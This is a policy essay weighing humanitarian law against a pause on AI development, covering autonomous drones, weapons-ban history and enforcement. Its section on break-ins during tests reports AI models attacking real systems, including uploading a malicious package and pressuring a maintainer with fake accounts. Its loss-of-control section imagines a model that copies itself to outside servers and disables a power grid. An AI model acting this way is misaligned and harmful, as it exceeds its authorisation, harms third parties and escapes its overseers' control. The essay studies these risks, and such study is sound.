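On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe the drone was fully autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's commands. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, with stored images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

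This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones. The published article did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Operators apparently chose the petrol station, and the drone, which had been trained on propane tanks, was to pick its final target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby before reaching the tanks. On this account, the deaths resulted from the operators' choice of target and the drone's later navigation failure.

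Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had already chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. Israel's older Harpy weapon, which circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then crashes into it, had similar abilities. The Zaporizhzhia drone still fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but people had left it few targeting choices.

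Whether humanitarian law would have prevented the deaths depends partly on whom the petrol station served. If it served only motorists, it was a civilian object and the law prohibited attacking it with any weapon. If it also fuelled army vehicles, it might have been a lawful target, but the planners would have had to weigh the likely deaths of staff and customers and consider attacking at a quieter hour or with a more reliable weapon. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and testing an experimental weapon over an inhabited city is incompatible with taking all feasible precautions.

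Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks existing law leaves a gap. The operators chose a category of target rather than a victim, and international criminal law requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone for deaths that nobody foresaw. This is a serious problem for punishment but a smaller one for prevention, because the duty of precaution already forbids planners from launching a drone if they cannot predict what it will do among civilians. An explicit ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC wants, would make that duty harder to dispute.

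The evidence for another case comes mainly from a drone maker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian troops in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*). The drones flew to the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two soldiers. Small Wars Journal describes the mission as a one-off test and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, so he has an interest in presenting the test as a success.

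Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so their deaths would not by themselves break humanitarian law. The instruction to destroy everything is harder to defend, because the law requires sparing soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and a drone following that instruction cannot do so. Existing law does little to address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people would have prohibited the mission.

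A pause would have had almost no effect on any of these drones, because training a model to detect a propane tank takes so little compute. Training a detector on 100,000 pictures, with 300 passes through each picture and 250 billion operations per pass, would take 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP threshold in the MIRI draft, below which anyone may train freely. A single H100 could finish the training in about two hours. A cap low enough to stop such training would also stop a large share of ordinary university research.

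### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

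In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm followed. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that this did not lower the rate of attacks.

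Humanitarian law did not apply to these incidents because they involved no armed conflict. Computer-crime laws prohibit unauthorised access, but they usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against testers who thought they were using a closed network. A company that suffered damage might sue for negligence. Regulators can also require developers to isolate their tests and report accidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable general models.

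The effect of a pause here depends on when it starts. If developers had stopped before training Claude Mythos 5, that model could not have attacked anyone. A pause that began today would leave it available, and a careless tester could repeat the mistake. It would help by keeping a more capable model out of the same faulty test, but a rule requiring secure test networks would address the immediate cause with far fewer drawbacks.

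### Crime, surveillance and jobs

Humanitarian law applies to criminals only when their acts are connected to an armed conflict. Domestic criminal law covers fraud, extortion and hacking, whether or not the offender uses AI, and cybercrime treaties help police work across borders. The worst weapons are a partial exception. The 1972 convention on biological weapons requires each party to stop anyone in its territory from developing them, in peacetime as well as war. A state that fully complied would therefore already be trying to stop a terrorist who used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, but the convention contains no rules for the chatbot.

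A pause would limit how much criminals' tools improve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of catastrophic misuse as high under light regulation and low under an international halt. They expect that without a halt, developers will release very capable models openly, and they argue that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

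Their halt covers deployment as well as development, however. A pause on training alone would leave existing open models on criminals' computers, so the risk would probably fall by less than their ratings imply. The pause would also delay better AI for finding security flaws and designing vaccines. Defenders could still gain on balance, because they would have time before anyone trained stronger models to repair the weaknesses that today's models can exploit.

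Neither approach offers much protection from domestic surveillance. Humanitarian law protects people under foreign occupation, but not citizens whose own government watches them in peacetime. The relevant rules come from human rights law, including the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and from national constitutions and data protection laws. These rules have gaps, such as the warrantless purchases of personal records that Amodei has complained about. A pause would do little to prevent this surveillance, since existing models can already combine such records.

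No international rule prevents an employer from replacing workers with software. Employment law may require notice, consultation or severance pay, and governments can retrain people or support their incomes. A pause would slow this change but not stop it, because businesses are still finding uses for the models they already have. Barnett and Scher list slower social disruption as an advantage of a halt and slower benefits as a drawback.

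### Loss of control

Humanitarian law offers very little protection against loss of control. Its duties fall on states, organised armed groups and individuals, and an AI system acting against its operators' wishes is none of these. Suppose a company's model copied itself to outside servers and shut down a country's power grid while pursuing a goal its developers never intended. No state would have used force against another, so there would be no international armed conflict. There would be no civil war either, because that requires an organised armed group, which lawyers have always taken to mean a group of people. A court could not order the model to distinguish between civilian and military targets, or punish it afterwards.

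The victim state might then bomb a data centre abroad where the model was running. That would start an armed conflict between states, and humanitarian law would govern the bombing but still not the model. Under other international law, the company's home state might owe compensation if it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent harm abroad, assuming anyone could claim it.

Humanitarian law would forbid an uncontrollable system in one narrow case, where the system is indiscriminate by nature. A military AI that spreads through enemy networks to disable air defences, and that its operators cannot recall, would fail a proper Article 36 review if it could just as easily disable hospitals. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains why this matters for systems that learn, which may exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee.

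This rule would still leave much uncovered. It applies to weapons and methods of warfare, so it would not cover a research model that an army runs on its own servers. It also covers only unlawful effects, and a system that ignored its orders over an empty sea might not have any. Control could fail during training, before there was a weapon to review. Even an honest government review could be wrong, because nobody has a reliable test of how a system much more capable than its testers will behave.

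A pause addresses loss of control directly, because a system powerful enough to overcome human control can't escape if nobody trains it. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. In their own judgement, the risk is high under light regulation and low under a halt. Someone who expects AI to be easier to control would see less benefit in stopping.

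Some risk would remain from existing models. The break-ins during the 2026 tests show that these models can already do serious things their developers did not want, although people could still stop them. Developers could also make these models more capable by giving them better tools or running thousands of copies together.

The larger difficulty with a pause is that the risk could return when it ends. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. If everyone waited ten years and then built it in the same way, the chance would still be 20%. If safety research halved that risk during the ten years, while existing models added a risk of 0.1% a year, the total would be about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show that most of the lasting reduction comes from what researchers learn. The delay itself has some value, since people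 would at least have those ten years.

Barnett and Scher accept that the necessary research could take decades, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The research might also be slower if researchers could not study more powerful models as developers built them.

A pause that covers only training could make the restart more dangerous. If methods kept improving threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could achieve 243 times as much with the same compute after five years. The first large training run after the pause might then produce a bigger jump in ability than any before it, leaving little time to notice problems. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would prevent most of this if everyone obeyed them, which is a reason to prefer a broad pause despite the harm to science.

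### War between great powers

AI could also make a major war more likely, for example if one country feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Humanitarian law would protect civilians and prisoners in such a war but would do nothing to prevent it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of an AI-related war as low under a coordinated halt, medium under light regulation, and high if the United States raced to dominate the technology. A halt removes much of the reason to race if each side believes the other has stopped.

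They are less optimistic about what they call lock-in, in which a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent. They rate that risk as middling under both a halt and light regulation. By their estimate, then, a pause would do little to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself, and a promise to obey the laws of war would do little to prevent this in peacetime.

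### If some parties cheat

The results for AI in war depend heavily on the assumption of full compliance. The duty to verify targets already bound the United States when the missiles hit Minab. In practice, humanitarian law reduces careless attacks without eliminating them, and the size of the reduction depends on how well armies obey. Partial compliance still helps considerably, because if nine attacks in ten follow the rules, the civilians near those nine are safer.

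For loss of control, a single violation of a pause could matter much more. Suppose five developers can build superintelligence, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying with the pause. The chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one violates it. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, the other four developers' compliance may not prevent it.

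This calculation overstates how fragile a pause is. A developer that cheats has to work in secret, probably with fewer chips and staff, and other governments may find the project before it succeeds. An imperfect pause would still delay the danger, though it could not rule it out. The delay would be less useful if the most careful developers stopped and the least careful carried on.

If a government secretly breaks the pause, the risk of misuse depends on what it does with the model. Criminals gain nothing if the model stays secret, but a leak could give them copies that nobody can take back. The pause could even raise the risk of war instead of lowering it, because a state that suspected a secret project might attack it, which the MIRI draft would permit as a last resort.

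Cheating makes no difference to harms that an approach would not prevent even if everyone complied. For example, humanitarian law would not prevent job loss, and a training cap would not have prevented the target lists in Gaza.

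## How is humanitarian law enforced, and do states obey it?

How well humanitarian law protects people in practice depends partly on what happens to those who break it. There is no world police force to arrest them, so enforcement is left to armies' own courts, claims between states, foreign courts, the International Criminal Court (ICC), fact-finding bodies and the UN Security Council. A powerful government can avoid most of these.

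### Courts-martial, claims between states and foreign courts

Armies are the first to enforce the law. Commanders must stop violations by their troops and report or punish the offenders, and military prosecutors can bring them to trial. Almost every soldier is subject to such a system, but outsiders cannot make a government use it. Nobody keeps a reliable worldwide count of these trials. After American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, US courts-martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three years under house arrest.

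Governments prosecute their enemies more readily than their own forces. In August 1945, Japanese officers in Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen, two months after an American incendiary raid destroyed 22% of the city's buildings. A commission convicted 25 officers of murdering these and other prisoners (Morrow 2009, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*), but no court tried anyone for the raid.

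A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations, even if nobody proves that an individual soldier had criminal intent. An injured state can sue at the International Court of Justice only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the Geneva Conventions contain no clause that grants it. Such cases are rare and slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over its conduct in the Congo war, and the court set compensation at $325 million in 2022.

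Under universal jurisdiction, a country can try a foreigner for crimes committed abroad against other foreigners. The Geneva Conventions require this for "grave breaches", the most serious violations in wars between states, such as wilful killing and torture. Every party must search for suspects and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. Prosecutors in 196 countries could in principle start a case, but in practice they need a suspect they can arrest, and serving presidents and foreign ministers are immune from foreign courts. Most defendants are people who have moved to the prosecuting country, such as Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian colonel who went to Germany as a refugee and received a life sentence there in 2022 for crimes against humanity.

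### The International Criminal Court and the UN

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It covers crimes committed since 1 July 2002 on a member's territory or by a member's national (Jo and Simmons 2016, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*). A member state or the Security Council can refer a situation to the court, and its prosecutor can also open one. The court steps in only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to act, and it depends on states to make arrests.

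About 125 states are members, but the two leading AI powers are not.

| State | Joined Additional Protocol I | Joined the ICC | Accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction | Security Council veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
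| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | Yes, but not for armed conflicts | No |

The ICC can investigate attacks by non-member states on the territory of its members. Ukraine is a member and the court's judges treat Palestine as one, so the court can investigate Russian drone attacks in Zaporizhzhia and Israeli strikes in Gaza. It has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu, but it relies on states to arrest them. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court could examine the strike on the school in Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case.

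The ICC convicted only five people of these crimes in its first twenty years. *Assessing the International Criminal Court* (2018) reports that critics call the court's record meagre. Of the 32 defendants Jo and Simmons counted in 2016, 14 were rebel leaders and 13 had held government posts.

Fact-finding bodies can establish what happened but cannot punish anyone. Protocol I provides for a standing commission, which can investigate a complaint only if both states have accepted its authority. The commission began work in 1991 and carried out its first inquiry in 2017, into an explosion that hit international observers in eastern Ukraine. Governments have used the UN Human Rights Council much more, which can create an inquiry by majority vote, with no veto. The Council created the mission that investigated the Minab strike.

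The Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers. It can impose sanctions, create courts and refer situations to the ICC, even in states that never joined the court. It created tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, and it referred Darfur to the ICC in 2005 and Libya in 2011. But any of the five permanent members can veto such measures, as Russia and China did over Syria in 2014. The Council is therefore very unlikely to act against the countries with the most advanced military AI.

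### What armies have done in past wars

Weak enforcement would matter less if states obeyed anyway. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed every war between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states that had not. The same was true of democracies that had signed and of wars in which both sides had signed. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition and campaigns against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims.

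Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, is more optimistic. He found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. His 2009 draft gives the figures. For each pair of warring states, he graded both sides on issues such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, according to how serious and how frequent their violations were. The 947 cases he could grade from evidence divide as follows:

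| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full: no reported violations | 385 | 41% |
| High: minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 306 | 32% |
| Low: frequent major violations, but some regard for the rule | 195 | 21% |
| None: major violations throughout | 61 | 6% |

The top row slightly overstates compliance, because Morrow counted a state as fully compliant on chemical and biological weapons if specialist sources reported no use, even if it had no such weapons.

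The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Valentino and colleagues looked only at the killing of civilians, the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance. They do disagree about democracies. *Restraint or Propellant?*, which also covers wars from 1900 to 2003, reports that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Morrow attributes part of democracies' bad record to aerial bombing. Democracies did most of this bombing, and no specific treaty regulated it.

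Morrow found that compliance was best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons. He argues that this is because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. If he is right, armies would be more likely to obey rules about AI that headquarters can apply, such as which software to field and what error rate to accept. They would be less likely to obey a rule that relies on thousands of officers checking every target properly, as is the case with the rules on protecting civilians.

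Morrow also found that each side's behaviour tends to match the other's. Both sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 cases, and more than one level apart in only 76. The match was closer if both had ratified the relevant treaty. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, gives the example of German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of Western prisoners died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, whose government had not ratified the treaty on prisoners of war. Nazi racial ideology explains that gap at least as well.

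Reciprocity would be a poor way to enforce rules on AI targeting. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, so an army may not answer one unlawful strike on civilians with another. Accidents also weaken reciprocity, because the victim cannot tell whether the enemy is trying to comply. A government whose school has just been bombed would have trouble telling a software error from a deliberate policy. Morrow warns that retaliation for such accidents can escalate.

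Other countries may also pressure an army. Prorok and Appel (2014), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, argue that states at war spare civilians if they expect strong enough coercion from third parties. This gives smaller states a reason to comply, but few countries could coerce the United States or China.

All these studies have trouble isolating the effect of a treaty. If states that never signed also follow the customary rule, comparing them with signatories will understate the law's effect. Every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so that comparison is no longer possible, and Chilton notes that joining no longer reveals much about a government's intentions. Morrow's data also stop in 1991 and leave out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. Membership can also do little to restrain a state. Nasu (2025) describes Russian forces in Ukraine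 targeting civilians indiscriminately and deporting children despite repeated calls to comply.

Governments might learn more about each other from a new treaty on AI. Chilton infers from Morrow's theory that negotiating and ratifying a treaty reveals which limits each state will accept. He adds that pressing reluctant states to ratify would be a mistake, because their signatures would then reveal nothing.

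### Whether courts and treaties change behaviour

The best evidence that the ICC deters governments comes from Jo and Simmons, who studied 101 countries with a history of civil war from 1989 to 2011. They estimate that a government deliberately kills about 47% fewer civilians as a member of the court than it would as a non-member. One more ICC investigation a year over three years was associated with a 43% fall in these killings. Jo and Simmons attribute the effect partly to fear of prosecution and partly to pressure from aid donors and human rights groups, which have more influence once a government has joined.

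Governments that were already becoming less violent may have been more likely to join the court. Jo and Simmons compared similar countries to account for this and got similar results, though they accept that matching cannot fully remove the problem. Their findings on rebels are weaker. In a correction, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that ratification may be associated with more killing by rebel groups, although the court's investigations still seemed to reduce it slightly.

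*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) reviews later studies, whose findings are very mixed. One suggests that in African civil wars the ICC deters only rebels, the opposite of what Jo and Simmons found. Another suggests that ICC interventions may worsen sexual violence by government forces. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, atrocities increased around the conviction of the rebel leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 and declined around the surrender of another rebel leader, Bosco Ntaganda, in 2013. In Dancy's own analysis, countries whose nationals received more and longer sentences from international courts had fewer atrocities over time. He thinks sentences work mainly by spreading norms rather than by frightening people.

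We can learn little from this evidence about careless targeting. Jo and Simmons counted only deliberate killings, not collateral damage, so their data would not include civilians who died because an army misidentified a building.

A review of 224 quantitative studies of international treaties found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of that review for policymakers, reports no measurable effect for treaties on humanitarian matters, security or human rights. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

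A treaty with no measurable effect has not necessarily failed, and Poirier and Hoffman say that some treaties have had too little rigorous study. But the finding is a reason for caution about both approaches to AI. A humanitarian-law commitment that only required armies to keep records and open them to a panel, with no penalty for violations, would rely on a kind of provision that has shown no effect. A pause would be a security treaty, so it would start with the same poor odds of having an effect. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and the surrender of chips, but the United States and China could each veto them.

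### Who is guilty when software proposed the target?

AI makes it harder to prove that an individual committed a war crime. Under the ICC's statute, prosecutors usually have to show intent and knowledge. For an attack on civilians, they must show that the accused meant to attack civilians. For a disproportionate attack, they must show that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

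In the invented town, 980 combatants and 248 civilians were still on the target list after two checks. Suppose a different officer approves each strike. Each officer can truthfully say that the target was probably a combatant, because about four in five were. Together the officers kill 248 civilians. The planner who decided that two checks were enough was best placed to foresee this, but approved no strikes. A prosecutor could argue that the planner knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, which the statute treats as intending their deaths. The defence would reply that the planner wanted every strike to hit a combatant.

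Charging the commander may not solve the problem, because a commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if the subordinate committed one. If the officers who approved the strikes lacked intent, or an autonomous weapon chose the targets, there may be no such crime.

Developers are even less likely to be convicted. The ICC cannot try companies, and its statute generally punishes people who assist a crime only if they meant to help it happen. An engineer who sold a poorly tested classifier probably had no such intent.

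Prosecutors would lack evidence if an army kept no logs. Even with good logs, a record of a click after twenty seconds shows that someone approved the strike, but not what that person had read or believed. Such records would be more useful in a case against a superior, because thousands of approvals at that speed would show that headquarters had set a pace at which nobody could verify anything.

Some scholars maintain that responsibility stays with people whatever the software does. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that responsibility is a relationship between human beings, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. She criticises work on "responsible AI" for concentrating on legal compliance, since lawful conduct is not always ethical. *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence*, in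 The Regulatory Review, summarises work by Mark Klamberg, who worries that armies will blame junior operators who had no real control over a system. He would first examine the responsibility of supervisors and others with more control.

These are good reasons to hold people responsible, but they do not establish the intent required for a criminal conviction. Schwarz herself says that scholars have written a great deal about the "responsibility gap" without closing it. The gap is older than AI. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

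The gap is mainly in criminal law. The state still owes compensation if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, though a court with jurisdiction may be hard to find. States could narrow the criminal gap by making reckless attacks on civilians an explicit war crime. A binding duty to estimate a system's error rate before using it would also give prosecutors proof of what officers knew.

### Acting before the harm or after it

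Some safeguards in humanitarian law apply in advance, such as weapons reviews, training and lawyers who check attack plans, but the government that wants to fight controls them. Outsiders usually become involved only after people have died, and often many years later. The International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga about nine years after his crimes. An army would probably have replaced an AI system several times before a court ruled on it.

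A pause is meant to take effect before anyone is harmed, but it also restricts developers whose models would never have hurt anybody, and it depends on a prediction that may be wrong. A court that examines a strike has the advantage of knowing what happened.

Acting after the fact can still do a lot of good when harms are limited and likely to recur. An inquiry into one bombed school can lead an army to correct its database before the next strike, and a commander who sees a colleague go to prison may be more careful. Jo and Simmons cite research on ordinary crime suggesting that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, but punishment is unlikely for the forces of a major power.

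Enforcing the law afterwards is much less useful against an irreversible catastrophe. Losing control of an AI would probably be an accident, so a law against intentional crimes would hardly apply. Liability for damage would not give developers enough reason for caution either. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It would have a financial reason to go ahead for any profit above $5 billion, even though the expected damage is 200 times that amount. A catastrophe that killed most people might also leave no court to hear a claim.

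Misuse by criminals falls between these cases. Police can catch a fraudster and recover some of the money, but they cannot take back an engineered pathogen once it has spread.

Under a pause, sanctions against a government that had secretly trained a dangerous model would also come too late if the model was already out of control.

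## What happened when earlier treaties banned the use of a weapon, or its development?

Some treaties ban only the use of a weapon in war, as humanitarian law usually does. Others also forbid states to develop or own it, which is closer to a pause on AI. Governments and scientists have also tried a few temporary halts.

| Restriction | What it banned | How others could check | Who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
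| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Dropping explosives from the air, for five years | No formal checks | Its parties, while air attack was barely possible |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using gas or germs in war | No formal checks | Most states, with breaches mainly against enemies who could not retaliate in kind |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | Complaints to the Security Council | Most parties, but not the Soviet Union |
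| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Most parties, but not Syria |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | No formal checks | Apparently every army |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Developing, making, keeping, transferring or using anti-personnel mines | Annual reports and outside monitors | Most parties, until five left |
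| Nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | All nuclear test explosions | Seismographs and air samples | Three powers, for almost three years |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | No formal checks | Apparently every laboratory |

### Bans on use

The 1899 ban on aerial bombing was a five-year moratorium. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* prohibited states from launching explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. It applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and it stopped applying if any other state entered the war. William Crozier, an American delegate, had opposed a permanent ban because accurate airships might one day make war shorter and less destructive. Anderson and Waxman made much the same argument about autonomous weapons in 2013.

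The moratorium held, but states gave up almost nothing by observing it, because the aircraft of the time could not mount a serious attack. The original ban expired just as aircraft were becoming useful as weapons. When delegates renewed the declaration in 1907, aeroplanes were flying, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join. Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, over Libya, and a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège in the first weeks of the First World War.

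The delegates of 1899 also banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a history of weapons bans since antiquity, describe how German troops evaded that wording at Ypres on 22 April 1915. The troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas. Britain and France protested and then used gas themselves, and by the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

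The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. It let states keep these weapons, and many joined on the condition that they could use gas against an enemy who used it first. All the major powers had stocks of gas in the Second World War. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities for years without using gas.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint mainly to fear of retaliation and to the limited value of gas against soldiers with masks. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's deaths. "No gas" was also a simple rule that both sides could understand without negotiating, and commanders kept control of the shells.

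The breaches fit this explanation, because a ban that rests on the threat of retaliation does little to protect people who cannot retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, both against people who could not respond with gas. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, did the same in China. Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s.

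The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covered a weapon that armies had hardly begun to acquire. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not research on them. Many armies could build such a laser, yet none has fielded one. They gave up little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The protocol also defines the weapon by its purpose rather than its power or wavelength, so better lasers did not make the ban obsolete.

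Rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances fared much worse. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. A surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shell and had no room for survivors, so its captain could not follow the rule without giving up his main advantage. All sides abandoned the rule during the Second World War. Attempts to spare cities from bombing broke down in 1940 after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain responded, with each government believing it was only retaliating.

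### Bans on development and possession

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may study pathogens for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while building a vast secret weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

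Most other parties seem to have complied, and no government now openly claims to have biological weapons. The choice was easy for some of them, such as the United States, which had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because officials thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's lack of verification with the difficulty of checking military AI, and warns that agreements without credible checks may provide limited security.

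The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the checks that the biological convention lacks. Its parties must declare their stocks, destroy them under supervision and open chemical plants to inspectors. The OPCW (2023), which carries out the inspections, has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that its 193 member states had declared.

Russia and the United States owned almost all of the declared chemical weapons, with roughly 40,000 and nearly 30,000 tonnes respectively, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States originally had ten years to destroy its stockpile and took twenty-six. Destroying a weapon safely can take far longer than agreeing to give it up, even when the owner cooperates.

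Inspectors have more trouble with weapons that a government does not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government gave up the weapons it had declared but hid others, and it continued to use chemical weapons against its own people. In 2021 the other parties imposed the mild penalty of suspending Syria's voting rights.

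Assad fell in December 2024. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained its voting rights at the OPCW in July 2026. The next month, thirteen years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

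Landmines come closest to a direct comparison, because states first tried rules on their use and later a full ban. A 1980 protocol allowed anti-personnel mines but required armies to keep them away from civilians, for example by fencing and marking minefields near towns. Many armies ignored it. Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 instead required its parties to give up the weapon. It relies on annual reports by governments and on a survey published by campaigners. That survey, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), reports that 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which soldiers can therefore no longer misuse. But the comparison makes a full ban look more effective than it is, because many of the states most determined to keep mines never joined. Russia, China, India and the United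 States are all outside the treaty.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to give notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The treaty does not let a state withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not permit either.

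The ban still has 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and the survey found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The five states that left had followed the rules for years. They withdrew openly and lawfully once they decided they needed mines against a neighbour that had never given them up.

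### Temporary halts

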